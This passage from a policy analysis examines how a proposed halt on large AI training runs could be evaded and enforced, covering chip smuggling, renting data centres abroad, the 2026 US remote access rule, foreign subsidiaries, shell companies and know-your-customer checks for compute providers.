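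Other estimates are lower, though their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The advertised stock implied that about 100,000 H100s were on sale in December 2024, although CNAS considers the data patchy and probably unreliable.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | H100s needed to exceed it within a year | Share of world stock | Forbidden runs a year possible with 660,000 chips |
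|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 80 | 0.0004% | 8,200 |
| 10^25 | 800 | 0.004% | 820 |
| 10^26 | 8,000 | 0.04% | 82 |
| 10^27 | 80,000 | 0.4% | 8 |

So governments could not rule out forbidden runs just by counting chips. Even Epoch AI's lower bound of 290,000 chips is more than three times the number needed for a run of 10^27 FLOP. If that were the limit, though, an evader would have to hide a very large data centre or coordinate many smaller ones.

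Unused or unexplained time on declared chips could also hide a training run. A data centre with 100,000 H100s provides 877 million chip-hours a year, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 of them, or 0.08%. The owner would have to account for more than 99.9% of the centre's chip-hours to rule out such a run.

But these totals overstate what any one company could do. The missing chips belong to many owners, and some are missing only from public sources. Selling restricted chips is also not illegal in China, so the government best placed to stop most of the smuggling was not helping to stop it. If China joined a halt, its police could trace the dealers' customers, who might give up their chips for compensation rather than face prosecution.

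The largest cluster a company could keep hidden is a better test of the weaker claim. If authorities found every cluster above 1,000 H100s, the largest secret training run possible in a year would use about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly four times the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3. The chips would cost around $31 million at the 2025 price. If clusters of up to 10,000 H100s went undetected, the largest run would use 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, and the chips would cost over $300 million. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out well-concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but a company would find it harder than a government to hide the building work, the electricity supply and the spending.

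For new models, the weaker claim is plausible until better algorithms make small runs worth the risk. It is much less plausible for further training of existing models, because a single server with eight H100s could reach the draft's stricter limit in a year. Countries that join the halt would have to tolerate some of this training or rely on employees to report it.

### Where the two views part

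Both sides accept that some cheating would happen. Whether it would stay small depends on five questions.

1. Does the ban follow a company abroad? The UN Scientific Advisory Board concedes that developers can rent data centres in other jurisdictions to get around checks that depend on a chip's location or shipment. Supporters of a halt would answer by denying chips to non-participating states, but some of those states already have them.

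2. Can a provider know its customer? Sales records lead investigators to the first buyer. If that buyer is a front for someone else, the provider or the authorities have to find out who is really using the chips.

3. Can inspectors tell training from other work? Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings would be enough against an owner who set out to deceive. They see more promise in restricting the data links between groups of chips, so that the chips could answer users' questions but not train a large model together. For checks built into the hardware, the UN board reports expert opinions ranging from about two years' work to total impossibility.

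4. Do exemptions stay narrow? The MIRI draft allows inspectors to approve runs even above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as self-driving cars and medicine. Each approval would give a company a lawful reason to keep both a large cluster and a team that knows how to train models.

5. Would insiders or auditors expose a breach? Scher ranks whistleblowers among the best means of finding covert projects. But a run on 80 chips might involve only a handful of people, all of whom had agreed to break the law.

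## Training abroad through rented data centres and foreign subsidiaries

A company may be able to train abroad without anyone breaking the law. Engineers can direct training from anywhere with an internet connection, so an American company could rent a cluster in Malaysia, either directly or through a Malaysian subsidiary, while its engineers stay in California.

Several governments might try to stop the training. Malaysia has authority over the data centre, and the United States has authority over the parent company, its managers and its money. Any country that supplied the chips can also attach conditions to their use. How effective these powers are depends on whether the host country has joined the halt and, if it hasn't, whether it imports its chips or makes its own.

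### Hosts that have joined the halt

A company that trained in another participating state would face the same limits as at home, and inspectors would monitor any rented cluster above the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit. Moving there would help only if the local authorities were less strict.

A government that has worked to attract data centres may be reluctant to search them, because they bring in a lot of money. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years. Meta had roughly that much worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel thought a lot of the Malaysian capacity was for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies.

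The two governments would also hold different pieces of the evidence. The home government knows the company and its staff, while the host government knows who owns the building and how much power it draws. They would have to share their records, or give them to an international inspectorate, to connect an unexplained cluster in one country with a research team in another.

Other countries can pressure a lax host country. When the United States tightened its chip controls in November 2026, it said it would watch for countries that tolerated evasion. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions and a lower status under US export rules among the threatened consequences. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister had already announced that data centres would have to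 disclose their chip imports and power use.

### How Chinese developers came to train abroad

A state that hasn't joined the halt has no obligation under it, so if that state imports its chips, other countries would have to apply pressure through its chip supply. The closest precedent is the American effort to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. The United States supplies the chips, and Singapore and Malaysia host them but have no such ban of their own.

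For years, American export law did not restrict this kind of rental. The law covers goods, software and technology that cross a border. In January 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, advised that selling computing capacity did not export any of these. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

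In October 2022 the United States stopped sales of the best AI chips to China. A year later the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restriction to chips sold anywhere in the world for an entity that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary could no longer buy H100s without a licence, even for a data centre in Singapore. BIS repeated this in its May 2026 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

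But National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rental. A subsidiary barred from buying the chips could apparently still rent them from a local company that had bought them. Demand shifted to rented chips, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, well above what the size of their economies would suggest. Patel described ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies.

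In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres, including in Singapore and Malaysia. They typically leased capacity from non-Chinese operators. DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips in China before the restrictions tightened.

The US government had tried to deal with the problem in January 2025, when BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country, with easier terms for close allies, and it added a control on exporting the weights (the learned parameters) of certain advanced models. Chip companies and allied governments objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that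 it would not enforce the rule, but it had no replacement ready.

The replacement took 18 months, and in the meantime BIS dealt with remote access only in particular settings. For example, a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, required licensed buyers to screen their customers and keep out unauthorised remote users.

### The remote access rule

The remote access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round the chip restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". It also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

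The rule requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

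This ultimate-parent test applies even when a subsidiary signs the lease. A ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese because the group has its headquarters in Beijing, even though its holding company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. Creating more subsidiaries does not avoid the threshold either, because it applies to everything that covered companies together receive from the data centre.

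Operators cannot escape the threshold by dividing the chips among linked buildings. The rule adds up the computing in "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, and a digital connection is enough to link them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest of their computing.

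Chips already abroad come under the rule when their use changes. If a Malaysian operator bought its chips legally for local customers and then starts renting more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. This applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made servers and chips in American cloud companies' data centres abroad.

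Suppliers must also find out about their customers' customers. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of a prohibited use, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. It must get information about the data centre's own checks, including whether Chinese or other covered parties directly or indirectly own or control any tenant. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

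The rule also applies to work done through intermediaries, because it covers access "to or for" a restricted company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a Malaysian firm rents chips to train a model for a Chinese developer, that use counts towards the threshold. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient in writing that a later change of use may need one.

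An exception covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, as online shops and social media do. Alibaba and ByteDance run large systems of this kind. The customer must use the computing only for such a system, the system must not generate new content or contain a model that does, and the supplier must report the customer's name, the amount of computing and the checks it made.

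Data centres that were already providing significant computing to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one risk "future export restrictions". WilmerHale observes that the rule does not define "significant" for this purpose, though BIS seems to mean the 12 million threshold. It also observes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift.

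BIS also required exporters to get licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where a separate exception covers approved companies.

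The rule restricts exports and transfers in foreign countries, so by its terms it does not cover chips in the United States, an omission that would matter a great deal in a halt. A Chinese company that rents from a data centre in Texas, for example, falls outside the rule.

### Was the rental already illegal?

BIS maintains that some of this rental has been illegal since 2023. In the introduction to the new rule, it says that chips were already "for an entity" in China if a Chinese company was a data centre's only remote user or remotely used more than half of its computing. Holland & Knight quotes the agency's claim that the earlier control "is not, and has never been limited" to direct buyers and users. BIS advises companies that broke the earlier control to report themselves.

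The older control, read this way, covers different data centres from the new one. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The older control does not apply because the tenant uses only 10% of the computing, but the new one does because 1,000 H100s provide 15.8 million TPP, which exceeds its threshold. If a site instead has 500 H100s and rents them all to the same company, the older control applies because the tenant is the exclusive user, but the new one does not because the site provides only 7.9 million TPP.

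Lawyers doubt the agency's claims about past deployments. Morrison Foerster calls them "contestable", and National Law Review mocks them as the discovery of a rule that nobody could see. Wiley's alert states flatly that US export controls did not bar remote access before November 2026. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the new rule as an attempt to address a gap.

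The wording gives BIS an argument, because "for" a company can cover more than "to" a company. But BIS had published advice to the contrary for more than a decade. It had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over cloud access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that authority. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale thinks it is unclear whether existing law supports every part of the new rule. A court might well refuse to punish a company that relied on BIS's advice.

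A halt with unclear rules on renting data centres would run into the same difficulty. Companies would interpret the unclear rules in their own favour, and prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone had broken the law on purpose.

### What 12 million TPP can train

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s at 15,840 TPP each, or 47 times the cluster limit in the MIRI draft. At 40% utilisation, these chips would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second and complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days.

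The table compares the threshold with the MIRI limit and with the amount of computing power the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import each year without a licence. All times assume 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

| Capacity allowed | H100s | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, unregistered cluster | 16 | 6 months | 5 years | 50 years |
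| Remote access rule, 12 million TPP | 758 | 4 days | 39 days | 13 months |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 26.9 million TPP | 1,698 | 41 hours | 17 days | 6 months |

A Chinese company could therefore rent 757 H100s from a foreign data centre without triggering the new control, and in under six weeks it could complete a training run that the MIRI draft would ban. The rule limits how much capacity a company has at one time, but not for how long. The company could also rent a similar amount from an unconnected data centre and train another model there.

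Renting costs much less than buying. At the 2025 price, 758 H100s would cost about $24 million. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes roughly 700,000 chip-hours, so renting the chips would cost less than $2 million at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour. The company would also have no chips to hide or sell afterwards.

The American threshold is reasonable for its purpose of slowing the development of leading Chinese models, which take far more computing than 10^24 FLOP. A halt with a lower limit would need a lower rental threshold, which would mean checking many more customers. A provider with 100,000 H100s has room for at most 131 tenants above the American threshold, but more than 5,800 above the MIRI limit of 16 H100s.

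### Effects in the first weeks

Suppliers reacted before BIS had announced any penalties under the new rule. Nvidia told the companies that build its chips into servers, including Dell and Supermicro, to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story based on unnamed sources. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. All four countries are on the new licensing list, so the remote access provisions may not have been the only reason for the halt.

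Aolani, a cloud company based in Singapore, had planned to lease advanced computing to ByteDance. Some of the bankers who had agreed to finance the project stopped issuing credit worth about $500 million, and ByteDance was considering whether to drop the deal. An executive at another cloud provider complained that nobody knew how to apply for the licence, even though the 90-day period had already begun. BIS issued guidance on 1 December and promised to review applications case by case.

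The effect on the models is less certain. Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.AI, had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November and missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* quotes a source who blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The source thought the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule took effect in the second half of November, so it is very unlikely to have caused the original delay, but it may lengthen it.

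Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, looks more exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person familiar with its operations told The Business Times that losing all its overseas computing could stretch the usual six months between releases to a year or more, and that capacity in China could not make up the difference. In that case, the next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027.

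These are forecasts by unnamed people, made a week after the rule took effect, but they fit what outside analysts expect. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that the loss of remote access would mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models, while measures against distillation would mainly affect post-training and smaller releases. If he is right, cutting off rented chips would hamper new models more than improvements to old ones. The MIRI draft's cluster limit had the same weakness.

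### What a loophole can prove

Chinese developers did most of this openly. They signed leases, banks financed the data centres, and the agency in charge had said in writing that its rules did not cover computing services. This shows that companies will find a gap in a rule and build an industry on it within a few years. Chip smuggling, which US law plainly forbade, is better evidence of how often they would break a clear rule.

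The precedent of Chinese companies training abroad makes evasion look easier, in one respect, than it would be under a halt. The United States was trying to restrain those companies from outside, mainly through its control over the chips, while China's government was not trying to stop them from training abroad. In a halt, a company's own government would be trying to stop it and could use all its domestic powers of investigation.

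BIS barred chip sales "for an entity" in China in October 2023 but took another three years to write a rule that clearly covered rental. During a delay that long, better algorithms would considerably weaken a fixed training limit. Negotiators would therefore do better to ban foreign rental in the original agreement than to wait for companies to discover the loophole.

How Nvidia and the banks reacted suggests that a clear rule can change the behaviour of businesses that have other customers to lose. But Moonshot is still looking for computing power. It has stepped up its efforts to rent it in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chip makers about using their processors. The rule also covers European data centres, though exporters do not need the new country licence to send chips to most of them. There is no sign that Moonshot intends to break the rule, and it could comply by applying for licences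 or staying below the threshold.

If the United States and other suppliers used the same method to enforce a halt, it would work best on data centres that needed more chips, because the main threat against a foreign operator is to cut off its future supplies. An operator that already had all the chips it wanted could ignore that threat until its chips wore out, which would be long enough for many training runs.

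### Hosts that make their own chips

A country that stays out of the halt has no duty to stop foreign companies from training AI there, and if it makes its own AI chips, no supplier can force it to. Very few countries are in this position for now. Taiwan and South Korea make the most advanced chips and memory, but they depend on machines and designs from abroad and would be under heavy pressure to join. China comes closest to having its own supply chain, which is one reason the MIRI draft treats its membership as essential.

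China's chips are not yet a full substitute for Nvidia's. Paul Triolo, of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that the Chinese industry still struggles to provide enough computing for training. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on Nvidia chips overseas, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year", which should show whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs and come close to the best Western developers' results.

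The limits in the MIRI draft are much lower than that. By common estimates, Huawei's Ascend 910C chips are about four-fifths as fast as H100s at 16-bit precision. About 410 of them could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, or about 820 if unreliable hardware halved the utilisation. A shortage that delays a Chinese flagship model by six months would therefore do little to prevent a run just above the draft's limit.

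An American company might still hesitate to train in China. It would have to adapt its software to different chips and trust a rival government with its model, and the move would be hard to hide from its own staff. If it trained there anyway, the United States could do nothing to the data centre, so it would have to act against the company.

Export pressure also encourages other countries to make their own chips. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen at first, but thinks the shift to domestic hardware could make Chinese developers less vulnerable to outside restrictions over time. A halt enforced mainly by withholding chips could have the same effect on any large country that stayed out.

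### Reaching a foreign subsidiary

A subsidiary is a separate legal person, and the country where it is incorporated has the first claim to regulate it. US courts also presume that an American statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. A law that only required "companies" to stop training might therefore leave their foreign subsidiaries free to continue. Legislators can write a law that covers those subsidiaries too, and US sanctions on Iran are the best-known example.

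Until 2012, a foreign subsidiary of an American company could generally trade with Iran as long as no Americans took part. The oilfield company Halliburton worked there through a subsidiary incorporated in the Cayman Islands and run from Dubai. After years of criticism, Congress closed the gap with the Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act. Foreign entities that an American company owns or controls must now follow most of the same prohibitions as the parent.

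A foreign entity falls under the ban if the American company holds at least 50% of its shares by vote or value, holds a majority of its board seats, or otherwise controls its actions, policies or personnel decisions. A subsidiary would therefore still be covered if its parent reduced its stake to 49% but kept control.

The civil penalty falls on the American parent, which the authorities can easily reach. In 2020 Berkshire Hathaway agreed to pay about $4.1 million because a Turkish subsidiary had sold about $383,000 worth of cutting tools to buyers it knew would send them to Iran. The subsidiary's managers had hidden the sales from the parent. The penalty was almost 11 times the value of the goods, but $4.1 million would be trivial compared with the value of a secret AI model.

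The Treasury's outbound investment rule, in force since January 2025, resembles a halt even more closely because it includes limits in FLOP. As issued, it bars Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and requires them to report some investments in companies whose systems are trained with more than 10^23. An American parent must also take "all reasonable steps to prohibit and prevent" its controlled foreign entities from making investments that the parent could not make itself.

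A halt could put the same duty on parent companies. Prosecutors would have to prove only that the parent failed to take reasonable steps to stop a training run in Malaysia, not that headquarters ordered it. The parent would have a reason to audit its subsidiaries, though there would be argument over what counts as reasonable steps.

The US Entity List, another export control, names foreign companies that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence. Under the traditional approach, its restrictions do not automatically cover a listed company's legally distinct subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS extended them to any entity in which listed companies, alone or together, directly or indirectly own at least 50%. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) describes this as closing a loophole and bringing the list into line with the Treasury's sanctions rule.

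The rule applies at each step in a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns 60% of a second company, which owns 50% of a third, the restrictions cover all three, even though the listed company's economic share of the third is 30%. A joint venture would also be covered if two listed companies each owned 25% of it.

The US government suspended the Affiliates Rule after about six weeks, following trade talks with China. The suspension was set to run from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). According to Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement Of The Affiliates Rule* (2025), the rule was expected to return on 10 November 2026 unless the government extended the suspension or removed the rule. It is uncertain whether it has returned. The suspension did not affect the separate chip controls that depend on where a company has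 its headquarters, but it showed that a government may give up a rule on subsidiaries in exchange for something else.

The host country can also resist. In 1982 the Reagan administration barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of a Texas company, refused to deliver an order because of the ban, but a court in The Hague required it to deliver. The administration lifted the ban within two months of the judgment. Since 1996, EU law has forbidden European companies, including American-owned ones, to comply with certain US sanctions.

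A company is unlikely to receive conflicting orders from two participating states, since both would want the training run stopped. It could well receive them if the run were in a non-participating state that valued the investment. The company would then probably obey the government that could hurt it more. For OpenAI or Anthropic, that would be the American government, because their headquarters and most of their staff are in the United States.

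Investigators would find it harder to get evidence than to establish jurisdiction. American police cannot search a data centre in a country that refuses to admit them. They can order the parent to produce records under its control, and the CLOUD Act of 2018 already lets them demand data that American cloud providers store abroad. These powers work for a subsidiary that appears in the parent's accounts, but not for a foreign company whose American owner is hidden from investigators.

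### Moving the headquarters, the staff or the model

A company could also try moving its headquarters abroad. The ultimate-parent test depends on where a group is headquartered, so the move might make an American company count as foreign. BIS anticipated this when it told suppliers to ask about control as well as ownership. National Law Review quotes BIS's aim of preventing companies from escaping the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

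Tax law offers a firmer solution. When an American company moves its legal home abroad through a merger, the United States generally still taxes the new parent as an American company if the old company's shareholders own at least 80% of it. This rule, which dates from 2004, doesn't apply if the company has substantial business in its new home country. A halt could treat AI companies that move abroad in the same way, and participating states could refuse to sell them chips or to let them serve customers.

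Governments may also prevent a company from taking its technology with it when it moves abroad. The AI start-up Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. Despite the move, China's commerce ministry announced a review in January 2026 of whether the deal complied with Chinese law on exports, technology transfer and foreign investment.

Staff are easier to move abroad than hardware, but a state can restrict what its citizens do anywhere in the world. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to apply their criminal law to prohibited acts by their nationals abroad. In October 2022 the United States used a similar power to stop Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, even if the work involved no American technology. Several Chinese chip companies lost American employees as a result.

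Such a law would reach only part of an AI company's workforce, because many researchers at American companies are citizens of other countries. A Canadian who left a laboratory in San Francisco to train models in a non-participating state would break the law only if Canada had joined the halt and extended its ban to Canadians abroad. The United States could still prosecute people who planned the move while on American soil.

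Model weights are the easiest thing to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the remote access rule removed that control. A halt would need a similar control, because a company that could not improve its model at home might send a copy to a subsidiary abroad that could.

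Even a strict export ban would come too late for models that anyone can download. DeepSeek and OpenAI have both published weights of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. A company in a non-participating state could rent 758 H100s and, in four days, take one of those models past the MIRI draft's limit on further training.

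## Shell companies and know-your-customer checks

A company that rented those chips in its own name would leave a contract for investigators to find, so it might have a shell company sign instead. A shell company has no real business of its own, but it is a legal person. Zimmerman notes in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* that it can hold bank accounts, own property and go to court. It can also rent chips. The provider (the firm renting them out) would see a customer with a name, an address and enough money, and nothing to connect it to an AI developer.

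The developer might own the shell through a chain of other companies, or a trusted friend might own it on the developer's behalf. An independent firm might also train the model as a contractor and hand it over. To detect all of these arrangements, the provider would have to learn who owns the customer, who is paying, and who will receive the model.

### A check, step by step

Banks have long had to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to prevent money laundering. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts the idea to companies that rent out computing power. Suppose a new firm asks one of these providers for 325 H100s for 90 days, enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP. At $2.50 per chip-hour, this would cost about $1.75 million.

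The provider would first check the firm's identity by collecting proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and a list of directors, and comparing them with government registers. This would expose a company that didn't exist, but a shell company would pass because it is registered.

The provider would then ask about beneficial owners. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition, which covers anyone who owns or controls at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it. Five people with 20% each would fall below the ownership threshold, so only the control test could identify them. The provider would take each beneficial owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number. But someone who has privately agreed to act for a developer would still look like a genuine owner.

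The source of the money is harder to disguise. A firm with no customers has to explain where it got $1.75 million, and if the money came from a loan or an investment, the provider can check the lender or investor too. Egan and Heim would treat unclear funding as a warning sign, and a customer that could not explain its funding might lose access.

Next, the customer would say what it wanted the chips for and name anyone it would sublet them to. The provider could not easily confirm the stated use, because cloud companies promise privacy and some sell "confidential computing", which prevents them from seeing a customer's data. But the order itself would offer some evidence, because the number of chips, the links between them and the hours of use tend to differ between training and inference.

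Monitoring would continue after the contract began. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer has used 50% and 80% of the permitted computing. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, this customer would trigger them on days 45 and 72, leaving 18 days to intervene after the second. With ten times as many chips, the run would take nine days and the last warning would come less than two days before the limit. Large orders would therefore need checking in advance. Egan and Heim thought this practical because sales teams usually negotiate such orders, but they were considering contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

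Finally, the provider would report high-risk customers to the government, which could order it to suspend their service. This is an advantage of renting out chips over selling them, since a provider can cut off a customer at any time but a seller cannot take its chips back.

### What became of the proposals

Egan and Heim wanted to show the US government who was developing frontier AI and to close a gap in its chip controls. They proposed starting the checks at roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by common estimates, so that only a handful of customers would be affected. The MIRI draft's ceiling is a twentieth of that, and the draft requires permission starting at a hundredth of its ceiling.

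In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a narrower version. American cloud providers would have had to identify their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The proposal rested on two executive orders, one from January 2021 on the malicious use of American cloud services and one from October 2023 on AI. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule. In June 2025 *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still described the rules as proposed.

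Even if the rule had been made final, it would have left a large gap for a halt, because it covered only foreign customers and not American shell companies. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed extending the checks to domestic customers who used frontier-scale computing. Providers would keep records, verify what customers told them, refuse service to those who broke the rules and help protect models from theft. Heim and colleagues think most of the necessary information already exists in billing records and basic technical data, so providers would not have to read customers' code. They warn that unless many countries adopt the scheme, AI work will move to those that do not.

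Later papers included customer checks in their designs for international agreements. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which is about how to pause AI worldwide, proposes that providers refuse large amounts of computing to unverified users and let regulators inspect their customer records and usage logs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that providers could turn away unlicensed developers.

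The US government has since relied on chip suppliers instead, and the remote access rule makes them ask foreign data centres about their customers. A legal advisory on Mondaq advises even operators that only house other people's machines to find out who owns and uses the chips in their buildings, and for what, because they could be liable for what a tenant or sub-tenant does. These checks are also aimed at foreign customers, but in a halt American companies would matter at least as much.

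### How easy it is to get an anonymous company

In a field experiment called *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson, Jason Sharman and their team sent 7,456 emails to more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries, asking for a company that nobody could trace to its owner. Sharman explains in *Global Shell Games* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2014) that the researchers posed as 21 fictitious people. Some seemed harmless, while others resembled money launderers, corrupt officials or people financing terrorism.

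International standards require such firms to establish who their clients are. Yet in 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for certified identity documents, and in about 22% it asked for no identity documents at all. Many firms never replied, so the success rate per email was lower. IFC Review's *Global Shell Games* gives a non-compliance rate of 9.2% for the American sample. At that rate, a buyer would have to approach about 11 firms (100 ÷ 9.2) to get one offer of an untraceable company. The international average was about 12 firms.

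Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, tested 1,639 firms in 176 countries and found that those in OECD countries, most of which are rich, complied significantly less often than those in tax havens. Firms in tax havens also responded when an email mentioned international law. A participating state that worried only about shells from Caribbean islands might overlook those formed in rich countries.

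The main experiment took place in 2011 and 2012, and many countries have tightened their rules since. The results show that shells were cheap and easy to obtain, but not that one would pass a provider's check. The researchers stopped at offers and did not try to rent anything with the companies. A shell would still need a bank account, and a provider that risks losing its licence or chip supply has far more reason to ask questions than a firm selling a company by email.

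How carefully providers check their customers would depend on enforcement. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce reporting by banks for more than a decade after 1972, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Providers would probably need to see a similar penalty before they took the checks seriously, because each check could lose them a sale.

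### The US ownership register

A provider can ask who owns a customer, but someone must be able to check the answer. Egan and Heim expected help from a register that the US Treasury opened in January 2024 under the Corporate Transparency Act, in which most small American companies would have had to name their beneficial owners.

The Treasury exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners in an interim rule in March 2025. In August 2026 it made the exemption permanent and said it would delete what American owners had already filed (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and they don't have to name American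 owners. If an American AI executive secretly owned a foreign shell company, the register would not show it.

This probably matters more to investigators than to providers. The law gave access mainly to government agencies and, with the customer's consent, to banks, so a cloud company could not have searched the register anyway. But an investigator checking 100 suspicious customers could have looked up all their owners in one place. Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* cautions that the change may not be permanent for domestic companies. The act still stands, so a government that wanted to enforce a halt could restore the requirement, but it would have to collect the deleted filings again.

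### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose reported chip imports exceeded Nvidia's count, has been under US investigation since 2024, and much about it is still disputed. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarises a New York Times investigation alleging that Megaspeed bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia processors and either made them available to Chinese companies or sent them to China. Shilov writes that the company began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud firm with state investors. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

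US authorities have confirmed an investigation but not these allegations. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. American and Singaporean officials also inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but has disclosed no charges against the company.

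On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. The official reason was a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The department did not find that any diversion had occurred. Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that one of the six is a subsidiary of Alibaba, and that Alibaba calls the listing a mistake.

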